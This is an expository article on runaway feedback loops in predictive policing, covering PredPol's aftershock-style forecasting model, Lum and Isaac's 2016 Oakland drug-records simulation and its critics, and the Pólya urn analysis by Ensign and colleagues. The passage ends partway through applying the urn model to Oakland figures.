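# Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing and What They Show About AI Systems That Shape Their Own Data

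## What predictive policing software does and what police records contain

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts from past crime records to decide where police patrol. Some forces have also scored named people, but the best-studied systems divide a city into small squares and estimate how likely a crime is in each square each day. Critics object that the records come partly from the patrols themselves. Officers who spend time in a square record offences there that would otherwise be missing from the data, and those records are used in the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, because the system's decisions change the data it uses to make later decisions, and machine learning researchers now use predictive policing as a standard example of one.

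Place-based forecasting grew out of hot spots policing, in which police commanders use simple density maps to find places with many recent recorded crimes and send patrols there. The rationale is that crime clusters heavily in a few places, so officers who patrol at random spend most of their time where little happens. In an experiment in Philadelphia, researchers ranked possible hot spots by the crime of the previous three years, counting the latest year in full, the year before at half weight and the earliest at a quarter. They selected 120 and randomly assigned foot patrols to 60 of them. New recruits walked those areas for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23 per cent lower than in the control areas. Few departments can sustain that much patrol. Forecasting software was meant to make an hour or two of patrol a day more effective by choosing better places.

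### From crime records to a patrol list

The best-known product, PredPol, applied a model that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how the model worked in trials with the Los Angeles Police Department and with Kent Police in England. (Several of them had a financial stake in PredPol, which matters more for their results than for their account of the method.)

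The program divided the map into squares measuring 150 by 150 metres, about one city block. Every hour, software on the Los Angeles police server copied the date, time, crime type and address from new crime reports. At four each morning the program refitted the model to the previous 365 days of records and gave every square a score. Commanders printed a map of the 20 squares with the highest scores and handed it out at roll call. Officers were told to use their free time to "get in the box" and to police as they saw fit once there. In Los Angeles the target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The 20 squares covered 1.32 per cent of the smallest of the three divisions in the trial and 0.38 per cent of the largest.

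The score comes from the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS model, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. In the version that Mohler and colleagues used, "nearby" means within the same square. The formula is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over every recorded crime i in square n before the present moment t, and

- λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in square n at time t, here in crimes per day;
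- μₙ is the background rate, the part of the square's crime level that stays constant over time;
- tᵢ is the time of recorded crime i;
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off;
- ω is the speed at which that effect fades.

In an invented example, θ is 0.2, so five crimes trigger one more on average, and ω is 0.1 per day. A new record then immediately adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the predicted rate, and this addition halves about every seven days. One square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or roughly seven a year, and records from 1, 5 and 20 days ago. These records add 0.018, 0.012 and 0.003, bringing the predicted rate to about 0.053 crimes per day, or one every 19 days. A second square has a much higher background rate, 0.05, but no recent records, so its predicted rate stays at 0.05. The first square ranks higher, but without yesterday's record its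 rate would be 0.035 and it would rank well below the second. A single record can therefore decide which of two squares gets the last place on the patrol list.

The program estimates the background rate, along with θ and ω, from the same records by alternating between two calculations until the numbers stop changing. The first calculates, for each record, the probability that the crime belonged to the background and the probability that an earlier crime triggered it. The second recomputes the parameters from those probabilities. Suppose one more crime enters the records of the first square above. The background accounts for 0.02 of the 0.053, so the procedure would treat the new record as 38 per cent background and 62 per cent aftershock. Spread over 365 days, the background share raises μₙ by about 0.001. This small increase lasts as long as the record stays in the one-year window, whereas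 the aftershock effect is mostly gone within a month.

This long memory is the main difference between the ETAS model and the maps that crime analysts draw by hand. A seven-day hot spot map ranks squares by the number of records from the past week. The Los Angeles analysts in the trial worked largely in that way, placing their boxes on or next to dots marking recently recorded crimes. In the Southwest Division, only 27 per cent of the analyst's squares reappeared on the next day's list, compared with 97 per cent of the model's. After thirty days, 62 per cent of the model's original squares were still on its list. A patrol plan based on the model therefore sends officers back to many of the same blocks for weeks.

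### Reported and discovered incidents

Each tᵢ in the formula is the time of an entry in a police database, so an offence that was never recorded has no effect on the score. The formula has no term for patrols, and Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for police intervention, which may cut short a run of crimes. The model also does not account for how each record came to exist.

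Crimes enter police records in two main ways. A reported incident is recorded because a member of the public told the police, as when a householder comes home to a broken window and calls. A discovered incident is recorded because officers were present and observed the offence, as when a patrol stops someone and finds drugs. The mix varies greatly by type of crime. Burglary and car theft reach the police mostly through victims, who want their property back or need a report for the insurer. Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so nearly every record of it depends on where officers were and whom they chose to search.

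Both routes miss many crimes. The standard American evidence comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which the Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of households about crimes they suffered, whether or not they told anyone. In the early 2020s, fewer than half of the violent crimes in the survey and only about a third of the property crimes had reached the police, but a large majority of car thefts were reported. The survey cannot measure offences without a direct victim, so the share of drug crime missing from police records is harder to establish, though it is very probably larger.

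Missing records can distort a forecast's ranking of places when the missing share differs from place to place. If victims everywhere reported half of all burglaries, every square's score would fall by about half, and the order of the squares, which is all that the patrol list uses, would on average stay the same. But people in one neighbourhood may trust the police less and call less often, and officers may spend more hours in another and so discover more crime. Mohler and colleagues note that all their target crimes are underreported and answer that the algorithm and the human analysts faced the same gap. That is a fair reply when comparing how well the two predict recorded crime, but testing whether either finds the places with the most crime requires evidence from outside the police database.

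### The loop in four steps

With the two kinds of record in hand, the feedback loop is easy to set out.

1. Records: the police database holds past incidents, some reported and some discovered.
2. Forecast: the model turns those records into a score for each square and a ranked list.
3. Patrol: officers spend extra time in the squares at the top of the list.
4. New records: the officers discover offences in those squares, the new incidents enter the database, and the next forecast starts from there.

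The two squares above have predicted rates of 0.035 and 0.05. If a patrol car waits in the first square for some unrelated reason and its officers record one offence, that square's predicted rate rises to 0.053 the next day. It then ranks above the second square, so the department sends officers there on the basis of the list. The order changes because of where the car waited, without any change in the underlying level of crime. If the car had waited in the second square, the order would have stayed the same.

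The R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes the same cycle in a July 2026 review of policing strategies and concludes that a neighbourhood can stay "hot" on the map regardless of how much crime there really is. The four steps alone do not establish a claim this strong, because they show that patrols can influence the forecast but not by how much. In a runaway loop, all patrols end up in one place, whatever the true difference in crime. In a milder case, called bounded amplification, the loop exaggerates the difference between two places but settles before one place gets all the patrols. A city would want to know which of these it has, since only bounded amplification may be tolerable.

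Two features of real policing can counteract the loop. People keep reporting incidents from squares that nobody patrols, which keeps those squares' scores up. Patrols may also deter crime, in which case step 4 produces fewer records from the patrolled squares rather than more. Because patrols sent by a forecast change the crime counts used to check it, Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy partly in "silent" tests, on days when officers did not receive the forecast being tested. Patrols therefore lower the count when they deter crime but raise it when officers discover crime that would otherwise go unrecorded. Discovery probably has little effect on burglary records, since officers seldom witness burglaries, but it accounts for nearly all records of drug offences. Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug records from Oakland, California, in their 2016 simulation, the best-known demonstration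 of the feedback loop.

The worry predates the software. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described a "ratchet effect" in criminal profiling. He wrote about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to squares on a map. If 6 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another group of equal size carry something illegal, the first group accounts for 60 per cent of offenders. Police who allocate searches in proportion to offenders would give that group 600 of their 1,000 searches. They would find 36 offenders in the first group and 16 in the second, so the first group would make up 69 per cent of those caught. If they used that figure to allocate the next year's searches, the first group's share of those caught would rise to 77 per cent, although nobody's behaviour had changed. The share rises because the police count the difference between the groups twice,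 first when they decide whom to search and again when they tally what they found.

Harcourt's ratchet starts only if the two groups offend at different rates. Suppose instead that both offend at 5 per cent, and that police split their searches 60–40 only because of the old records. They then find 30 offenders in 600 searches of one group and 20 in 400 searches of the other, which is 60–40 again. The error does not grow in this simple version, but the new data appear to confirm it every year.

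### Where the software stands in 2026

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and by 2019 the company had about 60 American police departments as customers, most of them mid-sized. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, after the police department's inspector general had found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. The same year, Santa Cruz, the company's home city, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which sells gunshot-detection sensors, began taking over its engineers, patents and customers. According to the R Street Institute, standalone forecasting tools have largely receded in the United States, but vendors now include prediction in wider packages under names such as "data fusion". Britain is expanding its use of forecasting.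 The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (August 2025) sets out plans for a crime map of England and Wales, fully operational by 2030, that will draw on data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the second phase aims to produce a street-level map. The Home Office already maps knife crime to within 0.1 square kilometres and, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, is paying for extra patrols in the worst places across 27 forces. If that map counts knives found in searches as well as stabbings, the extra patrols will add to its counts. In the European Union, place-based forecasting remains lawful under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial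 intelligence.

The Act does not ban all predictive policing, although news reports often say that it bans the practice. Article 5(1)(d), in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on that person's traits. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, predictions about places fall outside the ban in principle because they don't assess a specific individual. One of the Commission's examples of a permitted system, which closely resembles PredPol, scores areas of a city from earlier crime rates so that police can decide where to send more or fewer patrols. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets the exclusion the same way in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It also concludes that any system outside the ban will count as "high-risk" and carry extra duties, but this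 seems too broad, because the high-risk category that the Commission describes alongside the ban also concerns assessments of people. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Commission concedes that the line between places and people can blur. If a system uses a neighbourhood's score to judge someone who lives there, the Commission treats it as person-based, and the ban can apply.

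## The Oakland simulation of 2016

Block-level data on burglary or assault are hard to find from sources other than the police, but health surveys offer an independent measure of drug use. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on old drug records from Oakland, California, to see where it would have sent patrols, and used such a survey to check the results. Lum was a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco non-profit that applies statistics to human rights violations, and Isaac was a doctoral student in political science.

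They did this once with the police records unchanged and once with added offences that the extra patrols might have discovered. The two runs support different conclusions, and some objections to the study weaken only one conclusion.

### Two maps of drug crime

For their police data, Lum and Isaac took the drug incidents of 2010 and 2011 from the Oakland Police Department's crime reports. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, about 65 per cent of these incidents concerned possession, and the data included reports that led to no arrest or citation. Lum and Isaac plotted the 2010 incidents on a grid of 150-metre cells, the same size as PredPol's squares in Los Angeles. Most of the incidents fell in West Oakland and around International Boulevard and Fruitvale, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These clusters had about 200 times as many drug arrests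 as the areas outside them.

For the comparison map, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a list of invented residents who together match the make-up of a real city. In the mathematician Ursula Whitcher's account of the procedure, each invented resident had a gender, age, race, household income and home location, based on the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which a sample of Americans report their own drug use, to estimate the probability that a person with a given profile had used an illegal drug in the past year. They randomly labelled each invented resident a user or a non-user according to that probability, and counted the users in each cell.

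That 15 per cent was close to their estimate for white residents, and the estimates for other groups were similar or slightly lower. Because the rate varied so little, the map mainly reflects where people live. It shows drug users all over Oakland, with more along International Boulevard, where the population is denser.

The estimate has weaknesses, some of which Lum and Isaac acknowledged. It assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as people with similar profiles elsewhere in the country. Some respondents lie, although they have less reason to lie to health researchers than to the police. The estimate also gives the same weight to someone who smoked cannabis once in the year and someone who used heroin every day. It therefore maps drug users rather than drug offences, which could be distributed somewhat differently.

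### The first run: forecasts from unaltered records

Lum and Isaac used the ETAS model to produce a forecast for each day of 2011 from the previous six months of drug records. The algorithm then selected the cells with the highest predicted rates to receive extra patrols. In their slides on the study, *To Predict and Serve?*, Isaac and Lum (2016) explain that this run assumes extra patrols do not increase arrests in those cells. The new records entering the model each day were the ones Oakland's police had made in 2011, so this run contains no feedback loop.

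The algorithm flagged cells in the same districts as the 2010 records. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum writes that it would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of these patrols. Estimated drug use, though, was roughly equal across racial groups.

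The simulation does not include stops or searches, so "targeted" in these ratios can only mean that a person lives in a cell that the algorithm flagged. If 2 per cent of Black residents and 1 per cent of white residents lived in flagged cells on an average day, the ratio would be two. The ratios are much smaller than the 200-fold difference in arrests between districts because they compare racial groups, whose members live both inside and outside those districts.

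The first finding is that the forecast reproduces any bias already in the records. Lum told Science News that nothing was wrong with the algorithm, which had learned the patterns in the data as intended (*Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). Those patterns showed where the police had recorded drug crime. A patrol list can also exaggerate the differences between places, because the last cell on the list gets extra patrols and the next cell gets no extra patrols, even when their scores are almost the same. In their slides, Isaac and Lum describe the result as the old biases reproduced "in a much more precise and targeted way".

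A department that checked these forecasts only against its own records would probably have been satisfied with them, because the police went on recording drug crime in the same districts in 2011 and the forecasts would have matched many of the new entries. The problem appears only when the forecasts are compared with the survey-based map.

HRDAG adds that any reasonable machine learning model would have made very similar predictions from the same data. This is plausible, since the records were so concentrated, but Lum and Isaac tested only one model.

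### The second run: extra discoveries

In the second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers in a flagged cell would find some drug offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. They added these offences to the real records and used the combined data for the following days' forecasts.

Accounts differ on how the simulation added crimes. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes a 20 per cent chance on a given day that officers discover additional crimes in a flagged cell. Mic's news article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, for which both researchers gave interviews, describes a 20 per cent increase in reported crime in the places the algorithm chose.

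The difference is large in a cell with few drug records. Suppose a cell normally produces one drug record every 20 days and the algorithm flags it for 100 days in a row. The police would make 5 records there without any extra discoveries. A 20 per cent increase would bring the total to 6, while a 20 per cent daily chance of one extra record would bring it to about 25. The two rules give the same result only in a cell that already produces a record every day.

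Isaac's version is probably more reliable. He co-wrote the study, and his version better fits the result Mic reports, that the algorithm became "orders of magnitude" more confident in its predictions. Over time, the ETAS model's predicted rate for a cell roughly follows the rate of records there, so if records rose by only a fifth, the predicted rate should also rise by about a fifth.

Lum and Isaac measured the effect by comparing the predicted odds of crime in flagged cells with those in other cells. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the model gives flagged cells a 10 per cent chance of a drug crime on a given day and other cells a 1 per cent chance, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, a ratio of 11. Isaac reports that when the extra discoveries were included, the odds in flagged cells rose significantly relative to the rest of the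 city, compared with the first run. The model increasingly concentrated its predictions of drug crime in cells it had already flagged.

This second finding is separate from the copying of an old bias, because here the patrols make the records less representative than before. HRDAG points out that this would happen even if the police started with representative data. Suppose that the records capture half of all offences everywhere, so that one cell has 20 offences and 10 records and another has 18 offences and 9 records. The department sends its only extra patrol to the first cell, where officers discover two of the unrecorded offences. The first cell now has a third more records than the second, 12 against 9, although it has only about a tenth more offences.

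However, this finding depends on Lum and Isaac's assumption that officers would find more drugs in flagged cells. They had no data to test this, and their rule leaves out deterrence. The run does show how the ETAS model responds if patrols add records in the places it selects.

The simulation also does not demonstrate a runaway loop. Its rule adds records to flagged cells but removes none from the rest of the city, where the real 2011 records still enter the data in full. The extra discoveries are limited too, because a cell flagged every day has the same 20 per cent chance of them each time, however high its score. The rising odds are evidence of amplification, but the simulation cannot show whether all patrols would eventually end up in one place.

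### Do the objections defeat the findings?

Critics first questioned the comparison map, because people do not use drugs only at home. The map places every user at a home address, so the comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges. HRDAG replies that most drug use takes place indoors, in private homes or in social settings such as parties and nightclubs. It adds that most of the Oakland incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home.

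This answer is only partial, because users may commit drug offences away from home, such as in a nightclub, and about a third of the incidents did not concern possession. Police also tend to find drugs on people who are out in public. If West Oakland had an open-air drug market, it would have more drug offences than the number of users living there suggests. Some of the 200-fold difference in arrests would then reflect a real difference in crime, though the study offers no way to tell how much.

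The objection therefore weakens the claim that the police records were badly biased, though only an extreme concentration of drug offences would explain the whole gap. It does not change the racial ratios for targeted patrols, which depend on where the algorithm sends officers and where residents live. Black residents would still have had twice the exposure to those patrols, even if more of the patrols were in the right places. The objection also does not affect the feedback finding, because the second run does not use the comparison map.

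PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided it because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study hypothetical because PredPol did not forecast drug crime and Oakland did not use the software. Lum and Isaac replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an outside comparison, which is harder to find for property or violent crime. They also noted that Oakland had budgeted $158,400 over two years for PredPol before the police department cancelled the contract.

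Ferguson was right about Oakland, but the statement that PredPol did not predict drug crime was too strong. Isaac quotes a July 2012 email in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that "drug crime" was among the offences the company predicted. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the news site Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies. The reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server. Police in four places used the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. MacDonald replied that the company advises clients against including drug offences but leaves the decision to them. Piscataway's police chief did not recall that advice.

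Besides PredPol's customers, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, was also interested in drug forecasts. It included calls about drugs in the "street crime" category of a forecasting competition. A team led by George Mohler, a co-founder of PredPol, won prizes in the competition.

Still, only four of the 38 agencies made forecasts from drug records, and they did so against the company's advice. The Oakland figures should not be applied to forecasts of burglary or car theft, where police records may have quite different gaps. Lum and Isaac argue that the way officers collect data biases all police records. That may well be true, but their simulation measured the problem only for drugs. Both findings still serve as warnings about forecasts based on drug records.

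The most serious objection concerns the source of the records. In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), MacDonald said that PredPol uses crime reports, which he considers more objective than drug arrests. Taken literally, this objection does not apply, because the Oakland data also contained reports that had not led to an arrest. HRDAG concedes that its article simplified the description of the data for a general audience.

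But whether an incident led to an arrest matters less than whether the public reported it or the police discovered it. An officer can find drugs and write a report without arresting anyone, and that report feeds the loop just as an arrest would. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make the stronger argument that most place-based systems rely on crimes reported mainly by the public. They concede that a feedback loop may still be possible, but say it would draw patrols towards places where people are calling for help.

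HRDAG replies that people in different neighbourhoods report crime at different rates, so these records can be biased too. This supports the first finding, since a forecast will reproduce a bias in public reports just as it would a bias in arrests. It gives much weaker support to the second, because victims do not automatically call more often when a patrol car visits. More policing may increase reporting slightly. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54 per cent increase in the reporting rate for household larcenies. This effect is far smaller than the one Lum and Isaac assumed for drugs.

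Departments did not always keep the two kinds of record separate. According to The Markup, PredPol's automatic feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public, and nearly every agency combined different types of crime in a single prediction. Brantingham and colleagues limit their defence to reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system used arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Drug possession, which made up most of the Oakland data, is one of those crimes.

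## A mathematical model of why the loop runs away

Lum and Isaac's simulation did not show whether the loop ends with all patrols in one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) addresses that question with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The basic model includes only incidents that police discover, so it suits drug possession much better than burglary. The paper later adds reports from the public, which weaken the loop without removing it, and proposes a correction to the records.

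### Police records as balls in an urn

A city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each past crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and spends the day in the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the officer has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. If the officer discovers a crime there, the chance the next day rises to 61 in 101, or 60.4 per cent.

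Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who introduced it with Florian Eggenberger in 1923. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) explains that it began as a rough model of contagious disease, in which each infected patient a doctor sees makes the next patient more likely to be infected.

The policing version rests on five assumptions.

- The officer picks a district at random, and each district's chance equals its share of all the records.
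- A record shows only which district it came from. The urn ignores dates, addresses and types of crime.
- The officer records crime at its true rate. In a district with a crime rate of 10 per cent, one visit in ten produces a record.
- Crime rates stay the same. Patrols do not deter anyone, and offenders do not move.
- Every new record comes from a patrol, so a crime in the district that the officer did not visit leaves no trace.

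The assumption about true rates is generous to the police. The officer in the model has no prejudice and is equally observant in both districts, so any distortion must come from the choice of where to go. The assumption is also hard to satisfy, because the urn changes according to the number of discoveries per visit, which depends on how visible crime is as well as how common it is. If residents of two districts use drugs equally often, but those in A do so on the street and those in B at home, A has the higher rate in the model.

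Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by a proportional standard, under which a district with 60 per cent of the crime should receive 60 per cent of the patrols.

### When both districts have the same crime rate

Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Visits that find nothing don't change the urn, so only visits that produce a record matter. The table shows one possible run of ten such visits.

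| Record | Balls before (A–B) | Chance that the record comes from A | District | Balls after (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 50% | A | 2–1 |
| 2 | 2–1 | 67% | B | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2–2 | 50% | A | 3–2 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 60% | A | 4–2 |
| 5 | 4–2 | 67% | A | 5–2 |
| 6 | 5–2 | 71% | B | 5–3 |
| 7 | 5–3 | 63% | A | 6–3 |
| 8 | 6–3 | 67% | A | 7–3 |
| 9 | 7–3 | 70% | A | 8–3 |
| 10 | 8–3 | 73% | A | 9–3 |

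After ten records, A gets three patrols for every one in B, although the two districts have the same amount of crime. Most of this imbalance came from the early draws. The first record raised A's share from 50 to 67 per cent, while the tenth raised it only from 73 to 75.

This run is not unusual. Multiplying the chances of its ten outcomes gives a probability of 1 in 495. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that the order of the draws doesn't affect the probability, so each of the 45 sequences with eight records from A and two from B is equally likely. The chance of an 8–2 split is therefore 45 in 495, or 1 in 11, and every other split from 10–0 to 0–10 has the same chance. If the officer had tossed a fair coin each morning instead, all ten records would have come from A in about one run in a thousand, and the split would have been even in about a quarter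 of runs.

As the records accumulate, each new one counts for less and the share settles down. The value it settles at is random. Pemantle gives its probability distribution, the beta distribution, whose density at a share x is proportional to

x^(r − 1) × (1 − x)^(k − 1)

where r and k are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour the density is flat, so A's long-run share of patrols is as likely to be near 5 per cent as near 50. In general the average of the distribution is r/(r + k), the share in the starting records, and the spread shrinks as the starting records become more numerous. If the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, the long-run share averages 60 per cent with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If it starts with 600 and 400, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

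The formula does not include the true crime rate. If a department has 600 old records from A and 400 from B only because it used to patrol A more, it will keep sending roughly 60 per cent of its patrols to A indefinitely. This is the same self-confirming 60–40 split as in Harcourt's arithmetic on searches, with some chance variation added. If a department starts with only a handful of records, chance in the first weeks largely determines its long-term split. Economists call this behaviour "lock-in", and Pemantle notes that urns like this one have been used to explain why one of two equally good technologies captures most of a market.

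This is not yet a runaway loop, because neither district ends up with all the patrols. The urn never corrects an error in the records, but it doesn't tend to enlarge one when the two districts have equal rates.

### When one district has more crime

Let a be the chance that a visit to A produces a record and b the chance that a visit to B does. The urn holds T balls, and a share x of them is red. The next visit can change that share in two ways.

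- With probability x × a, the officer goes to A and discovers a crime. A's share then rises by (1 − x)/(T + 1).
- With probability (1 − x) × b, the officer goes to B and discovers a crime. A's share then falls by x/(T + 1).

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the two gives the average change in A's share:

(a − b) × x × (1 − x) / (T + 1)

When the rates are equal, a − b is zero, so on average the share does not change. When A has the higher rate, the share rises on average at every value between 0 and 100 per cent. The average change is zero only at 0 and 100, so the share cannot settle anywhere in between. It cannot settle at 0 either, because it still rises on average when it is close to 0. It must therefore approach 100 per cent.

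Ensign and colleagues rely on Renlund's theorem for this result. Renlund's proof covers urns in which each draw adds a fixed number of balls, but in the policing urn a visit may or may not add one. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) covers random additions, and the conclusion still holds. A's share of the patrols approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, even if nearly all the starting records came from B.

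All the patrols end up in the district where officers find crime more often, however small the difference. In the example Ensign and colleagues give, officers find crime on 11 per cent of visits to district A and 10 per cent of visits to district B. Under the proportional standard, A should get 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4 per cent. If the urn reaches exactly this share, the officer makes 11 visits to A for every 10 to B and also finds crime slightly more often on each visit to A. The difference is counted twice, as in Harcourt's ratchet, so the new records arrive in a ratio of 121 to 100. A then supplies 54.8 per cent of them, which moves the urn away from the correct share.

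One can reasonably argue that the urn is working as it should. Renlund's interest in urns came from models of learning. In his example, a brain chooses between two acts by drawing a ball, and adds a ball whenever the act brings a reward. Over time the brain comes to choose the rewarded act, which is the desired result. By analogy, a department whose only goal was to get as many discoveries as possible from its one officer should send him to A every day, since A yields more per visit and, in the model, never yields less however often he returns.

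But the police also owe something to the people in B, who end up with almost no patrols even though their crime rate is ten-elevenths of A's. The urn identifies which district has more crime, but its records greatly exaggerate the difference. Nearly all of them would come from A, so B would look close to crime-free.

### How long the takeover lasts

The theorem describes what happens as the number of visits grows without limit. It does not establish how long the takeover would take, which a police chief would want to know.

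Pemantle describes a neat way to find out. Imagine that the balls are bacteria, each of which divides at random moments independently of the rest, with red ones dividing at rate a and black ones at rate b. The next ball to divide is then red with exactly the probability that the next police record comes from A, so the two processes produce the same sequence of colours. Populations of this kind grow exponentially, the red one in proportion to e^(at) and the black one in proportion to e^(bt), where t is time on the bacteria's clock. Eliminating t leaves a direct relation between the two counts. Apart from a constant factor that depends on early luck,

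records from B ∝ (records from A)^(b/a)

With rates of 10 per cent in B and 11 per cent in A, B's count grows as A's count to the power 10/11, so the ratio of B's records to A's shrinks as A's count to the power −1/11. For that ratio to fall to a tenth of its value, A's records must multiply by 10^11, or 100 billion. If the urn starts with 500 records from each district and early luck favours neither, A will have about ten patrols for every one in B once the city has recorded some 50 trillion crimes in A.

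A's share passes the correct 52.4 per cent when its records have almost tripled, and reaches only 55 per cent when they have grown tenfold. The most quoted example of a runaway loop therefore produces only a small, bounded amplification over any period that a police department could last.

Larger differences change the picture quickly. The table gives the same calculation for four pairs of rates.

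| Visits that find a crime, B and A | Growth in A's records before B's falls tenfold relative to A's |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 100 times |
| 10% and 15% | 1,000 times |
| 10% and 12% | 1 million times |
| 10% and 11% | 100 billion times |

A department that starts forecasting with few records could reach a hundredfold increase. The runaway result therefore matters in practice when the two districts' discovery rates differ by a factor of about two, which is quite possible for drug offences if only one district has a street market.

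Officers never stop visiting B, but the visits come at longer and longer intervals. Janson's theorem implies that with rates of 10 per cent in B and 11 per cent in A, B's count grows without limit, roughly as the number of visits to the power 10/11, but more slowly than A's. "All patrols in one district" therefore means that A's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent.

### Why deleting old records speeds it up

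The takeover is slow because the urn never loses a ball. The average change in A's share has T + 1 in the denominator, so each new record shifts the balance less as records accumulate. Real systems discard older data. PredPol's program used only the latest 365 days because crime patterns change. Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn that loses 1 per cent of its balls each day.

Deleting the same percentage of both colours leaves their shares unchanged but makes the urn smaller, so the next record changes the shares more. With deletion, T levels off, so the drift towards A keeps its strength instead of fading as T grows. Each visit then lowers the ratio of B's records to A's by a fraction of about (a − b)/T on average, so the ratio declines exponentially.

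Suppose an urn holds steady at about 1,000 records, with rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Once A has most of the patrols, B's relative share falls tenfold after about 25,000 new records, compared with trillions in an urn that never discards records. If the city adds 1,000 records a year, so that a record lasts one year on average, the fall takes about 25 years. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, it takes less than five.

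Deleting old records also removes the protection that equal districts had. Pemantle reports a theorem about urns in which new balls keep a roughly constant weight relative to the contents, as they do when old records disappear at a steady rate. In such an urn, one colour's share goes to 0 or 100 per cent even if both colours multiply at the same rate, because random fluctuations no longer die down. The share keeps wandering until it comes close to one end, where one district gets so few visits that it can hardly recover. Two districts with identical crime therefore end up with all the patrols in one of them, and which one depends on chance and the starting records.

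District B, which has less crime, can end up with all the patrols for the same reason. Suppose the urn always holds 20 records because each new record replaces an old one at random, and each district starts with ten. The balance changes only when a record from one district replaces a record from the other. With rates of 11 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, each such change favours A with probability 11/21, whatever the current balance. The process is therefore like tossing a slightly loaded coin until one district has no records left. The standard formula for this kind of game gives B a 28 per cent chance of taking all the patrols. With 100 records and an even start, its chance drops below 1 per cent, but if only 10 of the 100 starting records come from A, it is 39 per cent. The result is also permanent in this version, because a district with no records can never be drawn again.

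In the urn model, deleting old data does not remove the bias of past patrols. By the time the old records are deleted, they have determined where the officer went, and the newer records reflect those visits.

### The urn with Oakland's figures

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with realistic numbers from three areas in the Oakland data that Lum and Isaac had used. These areas started with 609, 379 and 7 recorded drug incidents, and their estimated daily rates of drug crime were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. So the first area had 87 times as many records as the third but only about one and a half times as much estimated crime.

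The researchers paired the first area with each of the others and ran the urn 1,000 times per pair. Each run covered 1,000 days and removed 1 per cent of the balls daily. Since the crime rates exceed one crime a day, a single visit could add several balls. Under the proportional standard, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols when paired with the second and 61.0 per cent when paired with the third. Patrols concentrated in the first area instead of matching these shares.

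The pair of the first and third areas is less informative than the other, because the first area begins with 609 of the 616 records, or 98.9 per cent. It gets almost all the patrols from the first day, so the runs mainly confirm that the urn fails to correct a lopsided start. To reach 61.0 per cent, the first area's share would have had to move a long way against the urn's drift.

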